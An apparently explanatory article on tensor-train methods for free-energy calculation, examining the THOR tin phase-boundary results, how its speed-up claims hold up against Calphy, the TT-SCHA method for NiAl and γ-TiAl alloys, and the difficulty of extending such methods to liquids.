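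The free-energy curves cross at a shallow angle, so small errors in free energy shift the phase boundary considerably. In *Accurate Prediction of the α → β Phase Transformation Temperature in Tin*, Šesták, Mrovec and Friák (2026) calculated the transition temperature twice with the same machine-learning potential. The quasi-harmonic approximation gave 377 K, and full thermodynamic integration, which includes all the anharmonic motion, gave 288 K. At 300 K, the anharmonic motion lowered the free energy of β-tin by about 11 meV per atom and that of α-tin by about 2 meV per atom. This difference of 9 meV per atom lowered the transition temperature by 89 K, or about 10 K for each meV per atom.

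### The potential

Truong and colleagues used a modified embedded-atom (MEAM) potential, in which the energy also depends on the angles between bonds. They chose it because the reference calculation needed so many simulations. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Atomistic Simulations of Pure Tin Based on a New Modified Embedded-Atom Method*.

Ko and colleagues found a transition at 460 K with this potential, against the measured 286 K, although Truong and colleagues say it is known to model the transition temperature accurately. Ko and colleagues attributed the gap to their use of the quasi-harmonic approximation, noting that quantum-mechanical calculations with the same approximation gave 470 K. The result of Šesták and colleagues supports this explanation, since anharmonic motion lowered the transition temperature in their model, but it doesn't establish how far 460 K would fall.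 Other tin potentials give transition temperatures from 158 K to 303 K, and one reproduces the measured value because its developers fitted it to that value.

THOR and the reference used the same potential, so its errors do not affect the comparison between them.

### The reference calculation

The reference came from Calphy, the free-energy program of Menon and colleagues. Truong and colleagues ran it for both forms of tin at 41 pressures, every 0.05 GPa from 0 to 2 GPa, for a total of 82 temperature sweeps from 100 to 600 K. For each sweep, Calphy first finds the crystal's volume at the chosen pressure. It then calculates the absolute free energy at the starting temperature by its usual switch between an Einstein crystal and the real potential. Finally, it sweeps to the final temperature and back, recording the work, and uses that to calculate the free energy at all the temperatures in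 between.

During the sweep, Calphy keeps the thermostat at a fixed temperature and simulates heating by scaling down the potential energy. This works because the Boltzmann factor depends only on U/kT, so halving the potential energy has the same effect on it as doubling the temperature. Here, Calphy scales the energy down to one sixth to represent 600 K. It scales the pressure by the same factor and adds a known correction for the kinetic energy.

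Truong and colleagues used 10,000 steps for equilibration and 50,000 for the sweep, with a time step of 1 femtosecond. If the switch from the Einstein crystal was the same length and Calphy ran everything once, each sweep would have taken four legs of 60,000 steps, or 240,000 steps. The whole reference calculation, with 82 sweeps, would then have taken about 20 million steps, plus the initial runs that find the volume. Its total of 2,560 core hours works out to about 31 core hours per sweep.

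At each pressure, the temperature where the two values of G crossed gave one point on the reference boundary. Truong and colleagues then fitted these points to a grid of temperatures 25 K apart, on which they ran THOR.

### THOR's calculation and the agreement

THOR used the rank-one formula, which needs one fibre for α-tin and two for β-tin. Truong and colleagues first ran molecular dynamics at fixed volume to create the starting structure of each form at a given pressure. For each form and temperature, they then computed ln Z, obtained the pressure from its change with volume, and combined the two:

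G = (−kT ln Z + PV)/N

A small error in the pressure has little effect on the tin test, even though pressure was the harder test for copper and argon. If the computed pressure is too high by a small amount δ, the computed G per atom is too high by δ times the volume per atom. The true G rises with pressure at the same rate, so the error only moves the point along the correct curve. An error in the free energy itself does not cancel this way, so the tin test checks ln Z directly, which the energies and pressures of copper and argon did not.

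In the published phase diagram, the rank-one points lie in "close agreement" with the reference, but Truong and colleagues do not give the difference in kelvins. If "close" means within one 25 K step of the temperature grid, the errors in the free energies of the two forms differ by no more than about 2.5 meV per atom, or 0.07kT at 400 K. The Debye estimate of the error from ignoring coupled motion, as rank one does, was 0.234kT, or about 8 meV per atom at the same temperature. So either the error is much smaller in tin, or most of it cancels between the two structures. A table of free energies for each form would show which explanation is right.

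### Seconds, thousands of hours and weeks

On a 64-core machine, 2,560 core hours is 40 hours of work. THOR's 5 core hours would take just under five minutes on the same machine if the work divided evenly among the cores. That is a real gain, but the press release describes the two calculations in different terms.

The release says THOR computes the integral "in seconds rather than thousands of hours", and the paper's abstract also mentions seconds. That can describe the time for one value of Z. The whole tin boundary took five core hours, or 18,000 core-seconds, which an ordinary machine could not complete in seconds. If THOR covered Calphy's whole range in steps of 25 K, it computed 1,722 states (21 temperatures at 41 pressures in two forms) at about 10 core-seconds each. "Thousands of hours" fits the whole reference boundary, in core hours. The phrase therefore compares the time for one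 integral with the time for an entire phase diagram. Taken literally, going from 2,560 hours to 10 seconds would be a speed-up of about 900,000 times.

According to the release, such simulations usually take "weeks of supercomputer time", which is much more computing than the tin reference needed. Two weeks on 10,000 cores is 3.4 million core hours, about 1,300 times as much as the tin reference. A phase diagram with quantum-mechanical forces at every step could take that much. The tin reference would take about 15 minutes on 10,000 cores, assuming the 82 sweeps could use them all efficiently.

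For copper and argon, the only way to estimate the speedup is to count energy evaluations. A reference simulation for one temperature and density had 20,000 steps. For copper, a rank-one calculation with 21 grid points needs 21 evaluations at each of two volumes, or 42 in total. If an evaluation takes as long as a simulation step, the speedup is about 480. For argon at rank two, with the same core used everywhere, the speedup is closer to 100. Without that shortcut, rank two would need about 120,000 evaluations and be slower than the simulation. The laboratory's figure is plausible for copper but doubtful for argon.

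### Do the 5 hours include the preparatory simulations?

Truong and colleagues do not say whether the 5 core hours include the molecular dynamics runs that created the starting structures, how long those runs were, or how many atoms the tin cells contained. These details could change the ratio more than anything else.

If the preparatory cells were as large as Calphy's, 5 core hours would allow only about 38,000 simulation steps. That is fewer than 500 steps, or half a picosecond, for each of the two forms at each of the 41 pressures, which is too short to equilibrate a crystal. So the 5 hours probably don't include the preparation, unless it used much smaller cells or far fewer runs.

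If each of the 82 combinations instead needed a run of 20,000 steps, the same length as the copper and argon runs, the 82 runs would take about 213 core hours in cells of Calphy's size. The ratio would then fall from 512 to 12. In cells a tenth of the size, the runs would take about 21 core hours and the ratio would be 97.

Much of this preparation may be avoidable. α-tin has one lattice constant, and its static energy at a series of volumes would be enough to set up the calculation. β-tin has two, and their ratio can change with temperature and pressure, but minimising THOR's own free energy could give the best ratio. Each trial ratio would take a few dozen energy evaluations. Most of the speed-up would then remain, though Truong and colleagues did not test the method this way.

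### What else the ratio depends on

Calphy's computing time is proportional to the number of sweeps, and tin probably didn't need 82. According to the comparison by Šesták and colleagues, the MEAM potential puts α-tin 33 meV per atom below β-tin at zero temperature. Its lattice constants give volumes of about 35.6 and 27.6 Å³ per atom, so each GPa of pressure shifts the energy difference by 50 meV per atom in favour of β-tin. By this estimate, β-tin is stable at every temperature above about 0.66 GPa. There would then be no crossing at 27 of the 41 pressures, and the sweeps at those pressures would add nothing to the boundary. If THOR covered the same range, the same proportion of its work was unnecessary and the ratio is unaffected. But if THOR ran only near the boundary that Calphy had already found, Calphy's time includes a search that THOR did not have to make.

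Calphy can also trace a boundary more directly. Starting from one known crossing, it simulates both forms together while changing the temperature. It keeps their values of G equal by adjusting the pressure according to the Clausius–Clapeyron equation, which gives the slope of the boundary from the differences in enthalpy and volume. In a test on titanium, lines traced this way agreed very well with crossings that Menon and colleagues found by ordinary sweeps 0.25 GPa apart. They changed the temperature over 1 nanosecond. At that length, tracing the tin boundary would take about 4.5 million steps, including the search for the first crossing.

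The table shows how these choices affect the ratio. Every row except the first uses the step counts above and assumes that all steps of Calphy's simulations take the same amount of time.

| What one compares | Reference (core hours) | THOR (core hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published figures | 2,560 | 5 | 512 |
| THOR plus preparation in cells of Calphy's size | 2,560 | 218 | 12 |
| THOR plus preparation in cells a tenth as large | 2,560 | 26 | 97 |
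| Calphy without the pressures above 0.66 GPa | 874 | 5 | 175 |
| Calphy following the boundary directly | 585 | 5 | 117 |

The reference calculation may also have been more precise than the comparison required. In Menon and colleagues' test on iron, switching over 50 picoseconds gave a precision of 0.1 meV per atom, and the tin sweeps were just as long. For tin, 0.1 meV per atom corresponds to about 1 K, so if the noise was similar, the reference was far more precise than a comparison on a 25 K grid requires. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the simulation time, so accepting three times the error would cut the time about ninefold. The time can't be cut indefinitely, because faster switching loses more work as heat, and at some point the forward and backward runs no longer cancel that loss.

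More computing time does not improve THOR's accuracy in the same way. Once the grid is fine enough, the rank-one formula has a fixed error for each crystal. A fair comparison would measure how long each method takes to reach the same error, which requires knowing THOR's error first. Alexandrov and Petsev come closer to this in their later work on alloys, where they list the computation each method needs. The ratio between the two falls from 420–500 to 140–165 when they count all three of the runs they average.

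With a slower potential, THOR would save more core hours, but the ratio would not change much, because both methods spend most of their time evaluating the potential. If each evaluation took 100 times as long, the tin reference would need 256,000 core hours and THOR would need 500. Calphy can make up part of the difference by running most of the calculation with a fast potential and then switching to the slow one. The two potentials resemble each other more than either resembles an Einstein crystal, so the switch wastes less work as heat. For copper, Menon and colleagues found that this cut the switching time needed from 50 picoseconds to 10, which made the calculation about five times faster.

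The quasi-harmonic approximation takes about as much computation as THOR for a perfect crystal, but it is a poor choice for tin, where Šesták and colleagues found an error of 89 K. If THOR at rank one really stays within 25 K of full thermodynamic integration, it probably does better on tin than the quasi-harmonic approximation.

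## What happens when the crystal contains two elements?

For an ordered alloy, the 2025 method still gives good energies but less reliable pressures. In November 2026, Alexandrov and Petsev, who both worked on that method, measured its errors for nickel–aluminium (NiAl) and titanium–aluminium (γ-TiAl) and introduced a different method, TT-SCHA. It models the crystal as atoms joined by springs, finds the springs that best match the alloy at a given temperature, and adds corrections for what the springs leave out. It uses tensor trains for only a small part of the energy.

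In both alloys, each site belongs to a fixed element. In NiAl, each atom sits at the centre of a cube of atoms of the other element. In γ-TiAl, layers of titanium alternate with layers of aluminium on a slightly stretched face-centred cubic lattice. The calculations use published embedded-atom potentials. Alexandrov and Petsev state that they prepared the paper with the assistance of Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic AI model, but do not say which parts.

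### Direct TT-cross on an alloy

Truong and colleagues presented their method for crystals of identical atoms, but their general rank-one formula also covers alloys. From 100 to 800 K, it gave the energy to within 1 meV per atom for NiAl and 3 meV per atom for γ-TiAl. Energy is the easier test, since equipartition fixes most of it.

The pressure in NiAl was 6 to 7 percent too low when the variables were the x, y and z displacements of the atoms, and 14 to 16 percent too high when they were normal modes. In γ-TiAl, the error was 1 to 2 percent.

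Normal modes did worse even though they make rank one exact for a crystal of springs. Each mode spreads over the whole cell, so moving along one by its thermal width shifts each atom only slightly and barely reaches the anharmonic part of the energy. Most of that part appears when many modes are active at once, so rank one in these variables should be close to the quasi-harmonic approximation. In x, y and z displacements, rank one misses the harmonic coupling but includes the full shape of each atom's own energy valley, and the resulting errors probably cancel in part.

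Alexandrov and Petsev attribute the difficulty to the two interlocking sets of sites, whose atoms vibrate differently. That cannot be the whole explanation, because γ-TiAl also has two elements and its error was small. An error like NiAl's might have gone unnoticed in a crystal of one element, because an error of that size might not be visible in the 2025 graphs for copper.

### Why higher ranks did not reliably help

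Alexandrov and Petsev also tried higher ranks on a 54-atom cell of NiAl at 300 K, choosing the pivots by an adaptive search. The search failed completely in x, y and z displacements, as described earlier. In normal modes it worked better:

| Rank | Pressure error | Condition number of the worst pivot block | Core-seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.5% | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | +2.9% | 1,600 | 182 |
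| 3 | +2.8% | 3,700 | 443 |
| 4 | +2.2% | 26,000 | 935 |
| 6 | +2.0% | 510,000 | 2,124 |

The condition number measures how much inverting a matrix can magnify small relative errors in its entries. TT-cross inverts a pivot block at every link. As the rank rises, each new pivot adds less information, and the rows of the block become nearly dependent on one another. The block is then ill-conditioned, meaning its condition number is large.

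The cell has 159 normal modes, which form 12,561 pairs, and the anharmonic energy weakly couples every pair. The Boltzmann factor is the exponential of the sum of all these terms, so the rank needed to represent it also grows with the number of terms.

A pressure error of 2 percent remained at rank six. Monte Carlo sampling of the same integral agreed with molecular dynamics to 0.3 percent, so the error came from the tensor train. The tensor-train runs had reused the pivots from the central volume at the two neighbouring volumes, so Alexandrov and Petsev repeated the rank-four calculation with a new pivot search at each volume, using five sets of starting pivots. The pressure then scattered by 4 to 15 percent between sets. Its average differed from the Monte Carlo value by −6.6 to +3.1 percent, depending on the variables and the volume step.

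The scatter is large because the pressure depends on a small difference between two values of ln Z. For one starting set, new pivots changed ln Z by +0.071 at the smaller volume and −0.142 at the larger one. The difference between these changes, 0.213, divided by the volume step and multiplied by kT, shifts the pressure by about 0.18 GPa, or 9 percent. Reusing the pivots lets much of the error cancel between volumes, but five starting sets were too few to show whether reuse also causes the 2 percent bias.

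The rank-four train had a relative error of 0.82 to 1.00 at points drawn from the quadrature weights. A train that returned zero everywhere would have a relative error of 1, so the approximation was poor at typical points even when the pressure was nearly right. In another test, with pivots fixed at what the paper calls "thermal" positions, ranks two to eight gave pressures from −3.9 to 7.6 GPa, compared with 1.96 GPa from molecular dynamics.

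### Finding the best crystal of springs

TT-SCHA avoids representing the full Boltzmann factor. It builds on the self-consistent harmonic approximation (SCHA), which Hooton proposed in 1955 and Choquard and Werthamer developed further, according to *Anharmonic free energies and phonon dispersions from the stochastic self-consistent harmonic approximation* (2013). The idea is to compare the real crystal with a trial crystal of coupled springs:

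U_Φ = U₀ + ½ Σ Φ_kl u_k u_l

Here u_k is the displacement along coordinate k, and the matrix Φ contains the spring constants. The Boltzmann factor of the trial crystal is a Gaussian, so its free energy F_Φ has a closed form. Dividing the two configurational integrals gives an exact relation,

Z / Z_Φ = ⟨exp(−(U − U_Φ)/kT)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the average over the trial crystal. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Applying it and taking −kT times the logarithm gives the Gibbs–Bogoliubov bound:

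F ≤ F_Φ + ⟨U − U_Φ⟩

Every choice of springs thus gives a value at or above the true free energy, and the best springs give the lowest value. Setting the derivative of this bound to zero shows that, for the best springs, each entry of Φ must equal the corresponding second derivative of the real potential, averaged over the trial crystal's thermal motion. The quasi-harmonic approximation instead evaluates the second derivatives at the lattice sites.

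Since the motion depends on the springs and the springs depend on the motion, the program has to iterate:

1. Start with the second derivatives at the lattice sites as the springs.
2. Work out how far the atoms spread in a crystal with these springs.
3. Average the real potential's second derivatives over that spread.
4. Use the averages as the new springs, and repeat until they stop changing.

An example with one coordinate, U = x²/2 + x⁴/40 in units where kT is 1, shows how well this can work. The second derivative is 1 + 0.3x², and the average of x² for a spring of stiffness Φ is 1/Φ, so the condition is Φ = 1 + 0.3/Φ. Starting from 1, the iteration gives 1.300, 1.231, 1.244 and 1.241, and settles at 1.242. The bound is then 0.0596kT above the free energy of a spring of stiffness 1, and the exact free energy is 0.0571kT above it. A calculation that used the stiffness at the minimum, which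 is 1, would put this difference at zero.

In the alloys, each repetition reduces the remaining error in the springs by a factor of about eleven. At 800 K and fixed volume, the springs of NiAl are on average 3.6 percent stiffer than those at the lattice sites, but the four softest modes of the 128-atom cell become 45 percent stiffer. The lowest frequency of γ-TiAl instead falls from 3.63 to 3.49 terahertz.

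The averaging in step 3 used to take a lot of computation because each iteration needed high-order derivatives of the energy, as *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure* (2019) explains. Errea and coworkers avoided this by sampling arrangements at random from the trial crystal. TT-SCHA instead computes the averages by numerical integration.

### Correcting for what the springs miss

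Let W = U − U_Φ. The exact free energy is F_Φ − kT ln⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩, and the bound keeps only the average of W. Expanding the logarithm adds terms that depend on the variance of W and on its higher cumulants, which describe finer details of its distribution. Expanding the logarithm rather than the exponential keeps every correction proportional to the size of the crystal.

The self-consistency condition already removes the quadratic part of W. In both alloys, every site is a centre of symmetry, which removes the linear part as well. The largest remaining contribution comes from the third derivatives of the potential:

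F_b = −(kT/12) Σ X²

Each X is a third derivative, averaged over the trial crystal, multiplied by the thermal widths of its three coordinates and divided by kT. Physicists call this correction the bubble, after the shape of its diagram. It always lowers the free energy and grows roughly as the square of the temperature.

Three further terms, involving fourth derivatives, third derivatives, and products of the two, grow as the cube of the temperature. They have to be computed together because they largely cancel. For a 108-atom cell of γ-TiAl at 800 K, they are −23.9, +62.8 and −58.6 meV, totaling −19.7 meV. The bubble contributes −321.3 meV. Thermodynamic integration puts the true free energy 345.1 ± 3.3 meV below the bound, so the corrections leave 4.1 meV unexplained, or 0.04 meV per atom.

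Pressure shows how much each stage matters. The program computes the free energy at volumes 1 percent above and below the central one and takes the slope. At 800 K, in GPa:

| Contribution | NiAl | γ-TiAl |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent springs | 4.920 | 3.863 |
| Bubble | 0.166 | 0.163 |
| Three higher terms | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Total | 5.115 | 4.048 |
| Molecular dynamics, 1,024 atoms | 5.125 ± 0.006 | 4.042 ± 0.003 |

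The springs alone account for about 96 percent of the pressure in both alloys.

Once the program adds corrections, the result is no longer an upper bound on the true free energy. In the one-coordinate example, the first correction lowers 0.0596kT to 0.0564kT, slightly below the exact 0.0571kT. The series is also asymptotic, so adding more terms eventually makes the result worse. *Mode-coupling theory of lattice dynamics for classical and quantum crystals* (2023) cautions that higher-order corrections are harder to justify in strongly anharmonic crystals. As a safeguard, Alexandrov and Petsev check the ratio of the three higher terms to the bubble, and they make no claims for cases where it is not small. At 600 to 1000 K, the ratio is 0.08 to 0.13 in NiAl and 0.06 to 0.09 in γ-TiAl.

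### From hundreds of dimensions to three

Each stage needs averages of derivatives of U over a Gaussian with hundreds of coordinates. The embedded-atom form makes these averages manageable because a pair term depends only on the three components of the relative displacement of two atoms. In a Gaussian crystal, those components also follow a Gaussian, so the average is a three-dimensional integral however large the crystal is. With 24 points along each axis, the integral takes 13,824 function values.

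The embedding energy is harder because it depends on the electron density at an atom, to which all its neighbours contribute. Alexandrov and Petsev split the energy at the average density ρ̄:

F(ρ) = F(ρ̄) + F′(ρ̄)(ρ − ρ̄) + remainder

In this formula, F is the embedding energy and ρ is the density. The density is a sum of contributions from individual neighbours, so the linear part of F is a sum over pairs and can be added to the pair terms without approximation. The remainder contains only the curvature of F.

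The program represents the remainder as a tensor train. For a 128-atom cell of NiAl, the full grid would have about 10²⁶⁹ entries, but rank six is enough, or rank ten for the volume derivative. The rank is low because the remainder is close to the square of the density fluctuation. In suitable coordinates, that fluctuation is nearly a sum of one-variable functions. If the coordinates are split into two groups with partial sums a and b, the square of an exact sum is a² + 2ab + b². This has three products, so its rank is three for any number of coordinates.

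Choosing pivots is also difficult here, but for a different reason than in the Boltzmann factor. The remainder grows as atoms move away from their sites, so a search for large entries picks pivots at the edge of the grid, where atoms almost never go. In a test on the 54-atom cell, this made the average remainder about 7.5 times too large. Multiplying the remainder by the square root of the Gaussian weights before the search moves the pivots back to likely arrangements. With this change, a rank-three train agreed with Monte Carlo sampling to within the Monte Carlo error.

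The tensor train therefore contributes much less than in 2025, and most of the result comes from the self-consistent springs and the three-dimensional integrals over pairs. In NiAl at 300 K, the remainder supplies about 0.5 percent of the spring constants and 0.7 percent of the pressure. It is still necessary, because leaving it out at 600 to 1000 K changes the free energy of NiAl by 0.4 to 0.7 meV per atom and the pressure by 66 to 120 MPa, far more than the final disagreement with simulation.

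### Why the cost does not grow with the number of atoms

Each ingredient of the calculation involves one atom and its neighbours. In a perfect NiAl crystal, all nickel atoms have the same surroundings as each other, and the same is true of the aluminium atoms. The program therefore integrates the pairs around one atom of each element, 336 pairs in total, and builds one remainder for each element.

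The size of the crystal affects only the step where the program calculates how the displacements of different atoms are correlated. This step treats the vibrations as waves and solves a 6×6 matrix problem for each one, since the repeating unit has two atoms with three coordinates each. A larger crystal has more waves, but the step is fast. For NiAl at 800 K, finding the self-consistent springs took 69 to 72 seconds on one core for cells of 250 to 65,536 atoms, and 81 seconds for 524,288 atoms. An earlier version of the program, which stored the coupling between every pair of atoms, took 1,183 seconds for 1,024 atoms.

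For the corrections, the sums over waves become integrals, which gives the result for an infinite crystal. Alexandrov and Petsev evaluate these integrals at Sobol points, which fill the space more evenly than random points, with a few fixed random shifts. Their description of the calculation as free of random sampling is mostly accurate, since repeated runs use the same points and get the same values, but an integration error remains. They estimate this error at 0.2 percent for the bubble and 1 to 2 percent for parts of the higher terms. At 800 K, that is at most about 0.005 meV per atom for each term.

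### Tests against 65,536 atoms

The main reference was molecular dynamics with 65,536 atoms, a cell large enough to make finite-size errors negligible. For each alloy, Alexandrov and Petsev chose a volume where the pressure is close to zero at 600 K. They obtained the free energy there by Frenkel–Ladd integration, and at 700 to 1000 K by integrating the simulated energy over temperature. The TT-SCHA values are averages of three runs with different starting pivots. The largest differences over the five temperatures were:

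| Quantity | NiAl | γ-TiAl |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy (meV per atom) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Energy (meV per atom) | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Entropy (k per atom) | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |
| Pressure (MPa) | 20 | 6 |

The errors in the free energy, energy and entropy were all within limits set before the calculation, although the free energy error was close to its limit of 0.15 meV per atom. An error of this size is small enough for most purposes. In tin, for example, it would shift the transition temperature by little more than 1 K.

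The TT-SCHA free energy is 0.11 to 0.13 meV per atom below the simulation's at every temperature, while the statistical error of the Frenkel–Ladd value is only 0.004 meV. Missing higher terms should produce a gap that grows with temperature, but this one hardly changes. For NiAl, leaving out the three higher terms would reduce the gap to 0.01 meV at 600 K but increase it to 0.34 meV at 1000 K. The higher terms therefore improve the temperature dependence but leave a nearly constant offset unexplained. Small cells do not resolve this, since TT-SCHA is 0.026 ± 0.012 meV per atom above the sampled free energy in the 128-atom NiAl cell at 800 K.

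The calculated pressure of NiAl is too low by 5 MPa at 600 K and by 20 MPa at 1000 K, where the error is 0.8 percent of the total pressure. Adding a rough estimate of the next terms in the series would reduce the error to between 2 and 8 MPa. Alexandrov and Petsev say they have not established the cause.

Alexandrov and Petsev also compared their results for γ-TiAl with published calculations that used the same potential. Between 400 and 1000 K, their crystal expands by 1.038 percent along each side, compared with 1.05 percent from Monte Carlo sampling and 1.18 percent from the quasi-harmonic approximation. The elastic constants agree with published values to within 1 GPa, but that comparison is at zero temperature and does not involve tensor trains. TT-SCHA predicts that the elastic constant for stretching along one axis of the layers falls from 171 GPa at 300 K to 115 GPa at 1000 K. A single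 run at 1000 K can be off by about 5 GPa, so they averaged nine runs.

### What the speed-up depends on

The simulations took 463,000 core-seconds for NiAl and 411,000 for γ-TiAl. One TT-SCHA run over all five temperatures took 1,110 core-seconds for NiAl and 830 for γ-TiAl, which is 420 and 500 times fewer. The accuracy figures above come from three runs, which together took 140 and 165 times fewer core-seconds than the simulations.

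These ratios also depend on the simulations using 65,536 atoms. The statistical error per atom is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of atoms, while the computation required grows roughly in proportion to that number. If Alexandrov and Petsev had used 1,024 atoms, the simulations would have needed about 64 times less computation, and the statistical error would have been about 0.03 meV per atom, still well below the 0.13 meV difference. The smaller cell would, however, need a correction for its size. One TT-SCHA run would then need six to eight times less computation than the simulations, and three runs would need two to three times less.

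The paper's own measurements in small cells are consistent with this. For the free energy of 128 atoms, TT-SCHA took about 0.3 core hours and a chain of simulations about 0.5, a difference the paper does not claim as a speed advantage. Simulation takes less compute if one wants only the pressure. For NiAl, a 1,024-atom simulation took 98 to 130 core-seconds per temperature, while TT-SCHA took 174 to 260. TT-SCHA's advantage is largest when one needs precise free energies for a very large or infinite crystal.

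### What Alexandrov and Petsev prove, and where the method stops

The supplement proves that the split of the embedded-atom energy is exact, that the Gaussian averages follow exactly from a given tensor train, and that one atom of each element can stand for all the others. It also bounds the error of the self-consistent springs, provided each iteration brings any two nearby sets of springs closer by at least a fixed factor. The final error is then only slightly larger than the error of a single evaluation. This condition is unproved, and the factor was measured. Only numerical checks support the low rank of the remainder, and the temperature series has not been proved to converge.

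The starting pivots limit the accuracy of the pressure. With different pivots, the pressure typically varies by 2.4 MPa in NiAl and 3.5 MPa in γ-TiAl, and by up to 8.9 MPa at single points. Going from one pass of TT-cross to four reduced this scatter by a factor of only 1.18, and doubling the rank from 6 to 12 reduced it by a factor of 1.13. Both reductions were smaller than the factor of two that Alexandrov and Petsev had decided beforehand to require before considering the scatter controllable, so they average three runs.

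TT-SCHA expands around a single crystal structure well below its melting point. Alexandrov and Petsev exclude phase transitions, melting, and defects that strongly displace nearby atoms. In principle, one could still compute the free energies of two stable structures separately and compare them, as the 2025 paper did for tin, but Alexandrov and Petsev do not.

The tests also cover only two potentials, both of the embedded-atom type, and the argument for low rank does not extend to other forms. Embedded-atom potentials are fast, so the method saves computation where simulation is already practical. The method does not yet have a version for the slower machine-learning potentials. *Iterative learning scheme for crystal structure prediction with anharmonic lattice dynamics* (2025) shows that the randomly sampled version of SCHA works with them. That version can also include the quantum motion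 of the nuclei, according to the review *The Stochastic Self-Consistent Harmonic Approximation* (2021), whereas TT-SCHA is classical.

Many alloys are also disordered, with two elements sharing the same sites in no fixed pattern. Their free energy depends on the number of ways to distribute the elements and on the energy of each arrangement. Menon, Poul and colleagues (2026), in *Computing binary alloy phase diagrams with explicit configurational and vibrational entropy*, point out that the stability of such mixtures depends on configurational entropy that the simple formula for ideal mixing does not capture. TT-SCHA integrates over the vibrations of only one arrangement, so it cannot yet produce the phase diagram of a disordered alloy.

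## Can tensor networks compute such integrals for liquids and disordered matter?

Researchers have so far used tensor networks to compute such integrals only for simplified systems. The closest result to a real liquid is the absolute free energy of hard discs moving in a plane. Other groups have compressed different quantities that are easier to handle than the full Boltzmann factor, such as correlations between pairs of atoms or an energy added to a simulation.

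### Why a liquid is harder than a crystal

THOR's crystal method needs one dominant energy minimum and a lattice, and a liquid has neither. A liquid's atoms drift among a huge number of minima, so the grids can't be centred on fixed sites, and each coordinate has to cover the whole container. The atoms' surroundings also differ, so one fibre can't represent all the others. TT-SCHA has the same limitation, since it expands around a single structure and excludes melting. Truong and colleagues are optimistic that studying the Boltzmann factor's symmetries will let them extend their method, but they don't propose a way to treat liquids.

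Identical atoms cause another problem. In a crystal, one can assign each atom to a site and ignore the other N! − 1 assignments. In a liquid, atoms change places as they diffuse, so the tensor train has to represent every assignment. Suppose N labelled atoms occupy N sites, one per site, and we cut the train after half of the atoms. The atoms on the right can only occupy the sites that those on the left leave empty, so the rank at the cut equals the number of ways to choose half of the sites, which is 6 for four atoms and about 600 million for 32.

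Even for two atoms, the weights are hard to compress if the atoms share the same space. Suppose both atoms are on a line of 100 grid points, and the weight is 0 if they are on the same point and 1 otherwise. The table of weights is then a 100×100 matrix of ones with zeros along the diagonal. A rank-one approximation has an error of 10 percent, and rank 50 only reduces it to 7 percent. Getting below 1 percent requires the full rank of 100. In a crystal, neighbouring atoms stay near different sites, so their grids need not overlap and the diagonal of zeros doesn't appear.

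*Tensor Networks for Liquids in Heterogeneous Systems* (Johnson, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with a smoothed Lennard-Jones potential. The link between the x coordinates of two different atoms barely compressed, while the link between the x and y coordinates of one atom compressed well.

The atoms in a glass stay near one energy minimum for a long time, so one could write THOR's general rank-one formula for that minimum, with separate fibres for each atom. But the glass could have settled into a vast number of other minima, and a complete configurational integral would have to include them too.

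### Compressing correlations between pairs

Johnson and colleagues avoid the full Boltzmann factor. They compute the density of a liquid and its pair correlation function g, which compares the chance of finding two atoms at given positions with the chance if they were independent. With h = g − 1 and a uniform density n, the Ornstein–Zernike equation is

h(r₁₂) = c(r₁₂) + n ∫ c(r₁₃) h(r₃₂) dr₃

The function c is the direct correlation between two atoms, and the integral adds their indirect correlation through a third atom. Since h and c are both unknown, solving for them requires a second equation. Johnson and colleagues use the Percus–Yevick approximation, 1 + h = exp(−u/kT)(1 + h − c), where u is the pair potential. They start with a guess and apply the two equations repeatedly until h and c stop changing.

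In a uniform liquid, both functions depend only on the distance between two atoms. Johnson and colleagues store them as quantized tensor trains, which write the distance as a binary number and use one core for each digit. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, 316 numbers replace a grid of 65,536 points. The result differs from molecular dynamics by about 12 percent. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁰ hardly changes this difference, so the error comes from the Percus–Yevick approximation. The compression has little practical value here because an ordinary grid of about 500 points is enough, and the train is faster only when the grid has more than about ten million points.

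The tensor train is more useful for a liquid between two parallel plates. The correlations between two atoms then depend on three variables, which are each atom's distance from one plate and the atoms' separation along the plates. The joint dependence on the two distances does not compress, so Johnson and colleagues put both distances in one core and the separation in another. Ranks of 3 to 11 were enough, and the calculation was faster than on a full grid. The density profiles were close to those from molecular dynamics for gaps of both 10 and 3 Lennard-Jones length units (one unit is roughly an atom's diameter). In the narrower gap, correlations taken from a uniform liquid gave the wrong density everywhere.

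These are three-dimensional liquids with no fixed number of atoms, but the confined fluid was an easy case. Although dense, it was far hotter than an ordinary liquid, with a temperature of 50 in reduced units, about 38 times the critical temperature. Raising the rank also cannot make the method exact, because that would require including correlations among three or more atoms, which Johnson and colleagues say would need either very large ranks or very large cores.

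### Building the train one interaction at a time

Grimm, Staat and Eaves (2026), in *The Integral Decimation Method for Quantum Dynamics and Statistical Mechanics*, do compress the Boltzmann factor, but they build the train by algebra instead of sampling. If the energy is a sum of terms, its Boltzmann factor is a product with one factor for each term. The procedure uses this as follows:

1. Start with a train that equals 1 everywhere, which has rank one.
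2. Multiply it by the Boltzmann factor of one term, such as the interaction of one pair.
3. The multiplication raises the rank, so compress the train with singular value decompositions and discard the smallest singular values.
4. Repeat until every term is included.

This method has no pivots, so it avoids the risk that a pivot search will miss a narrow peak. However, it needs an energy that splits into terms with only a few variables each, and THOR's argon potential, a neural network, does not have that form. The number of terms also matters, because without compression the rank would grow by another factor with each multiplication.

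Grimm and colleagues tested the method on the chiral XY model, a line of 20 spins that can each point in any direction in a plane. The interaction energy of neighbouring spins is lowest when they differ by a fixed angle, while a field lowers the energy of certain directions. They represented the cores with 51 polynomials per variable, which they could integrate and differentiate exactly. They also included the inverse temperature as an extra variable on each bond, so one tensor train gave results over a continuous range of temperatures. The free energy, entropy, internal energy and heat capacity were indistinguishable from those of the transfer-matrix method, which solves this model with a chain of one-dimensional integrals. Grimm and colleagues also simulated a quantum chain with up to 40 levels. The results agreed with a numerically exact method at four levels, but there was no reference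 for 40.

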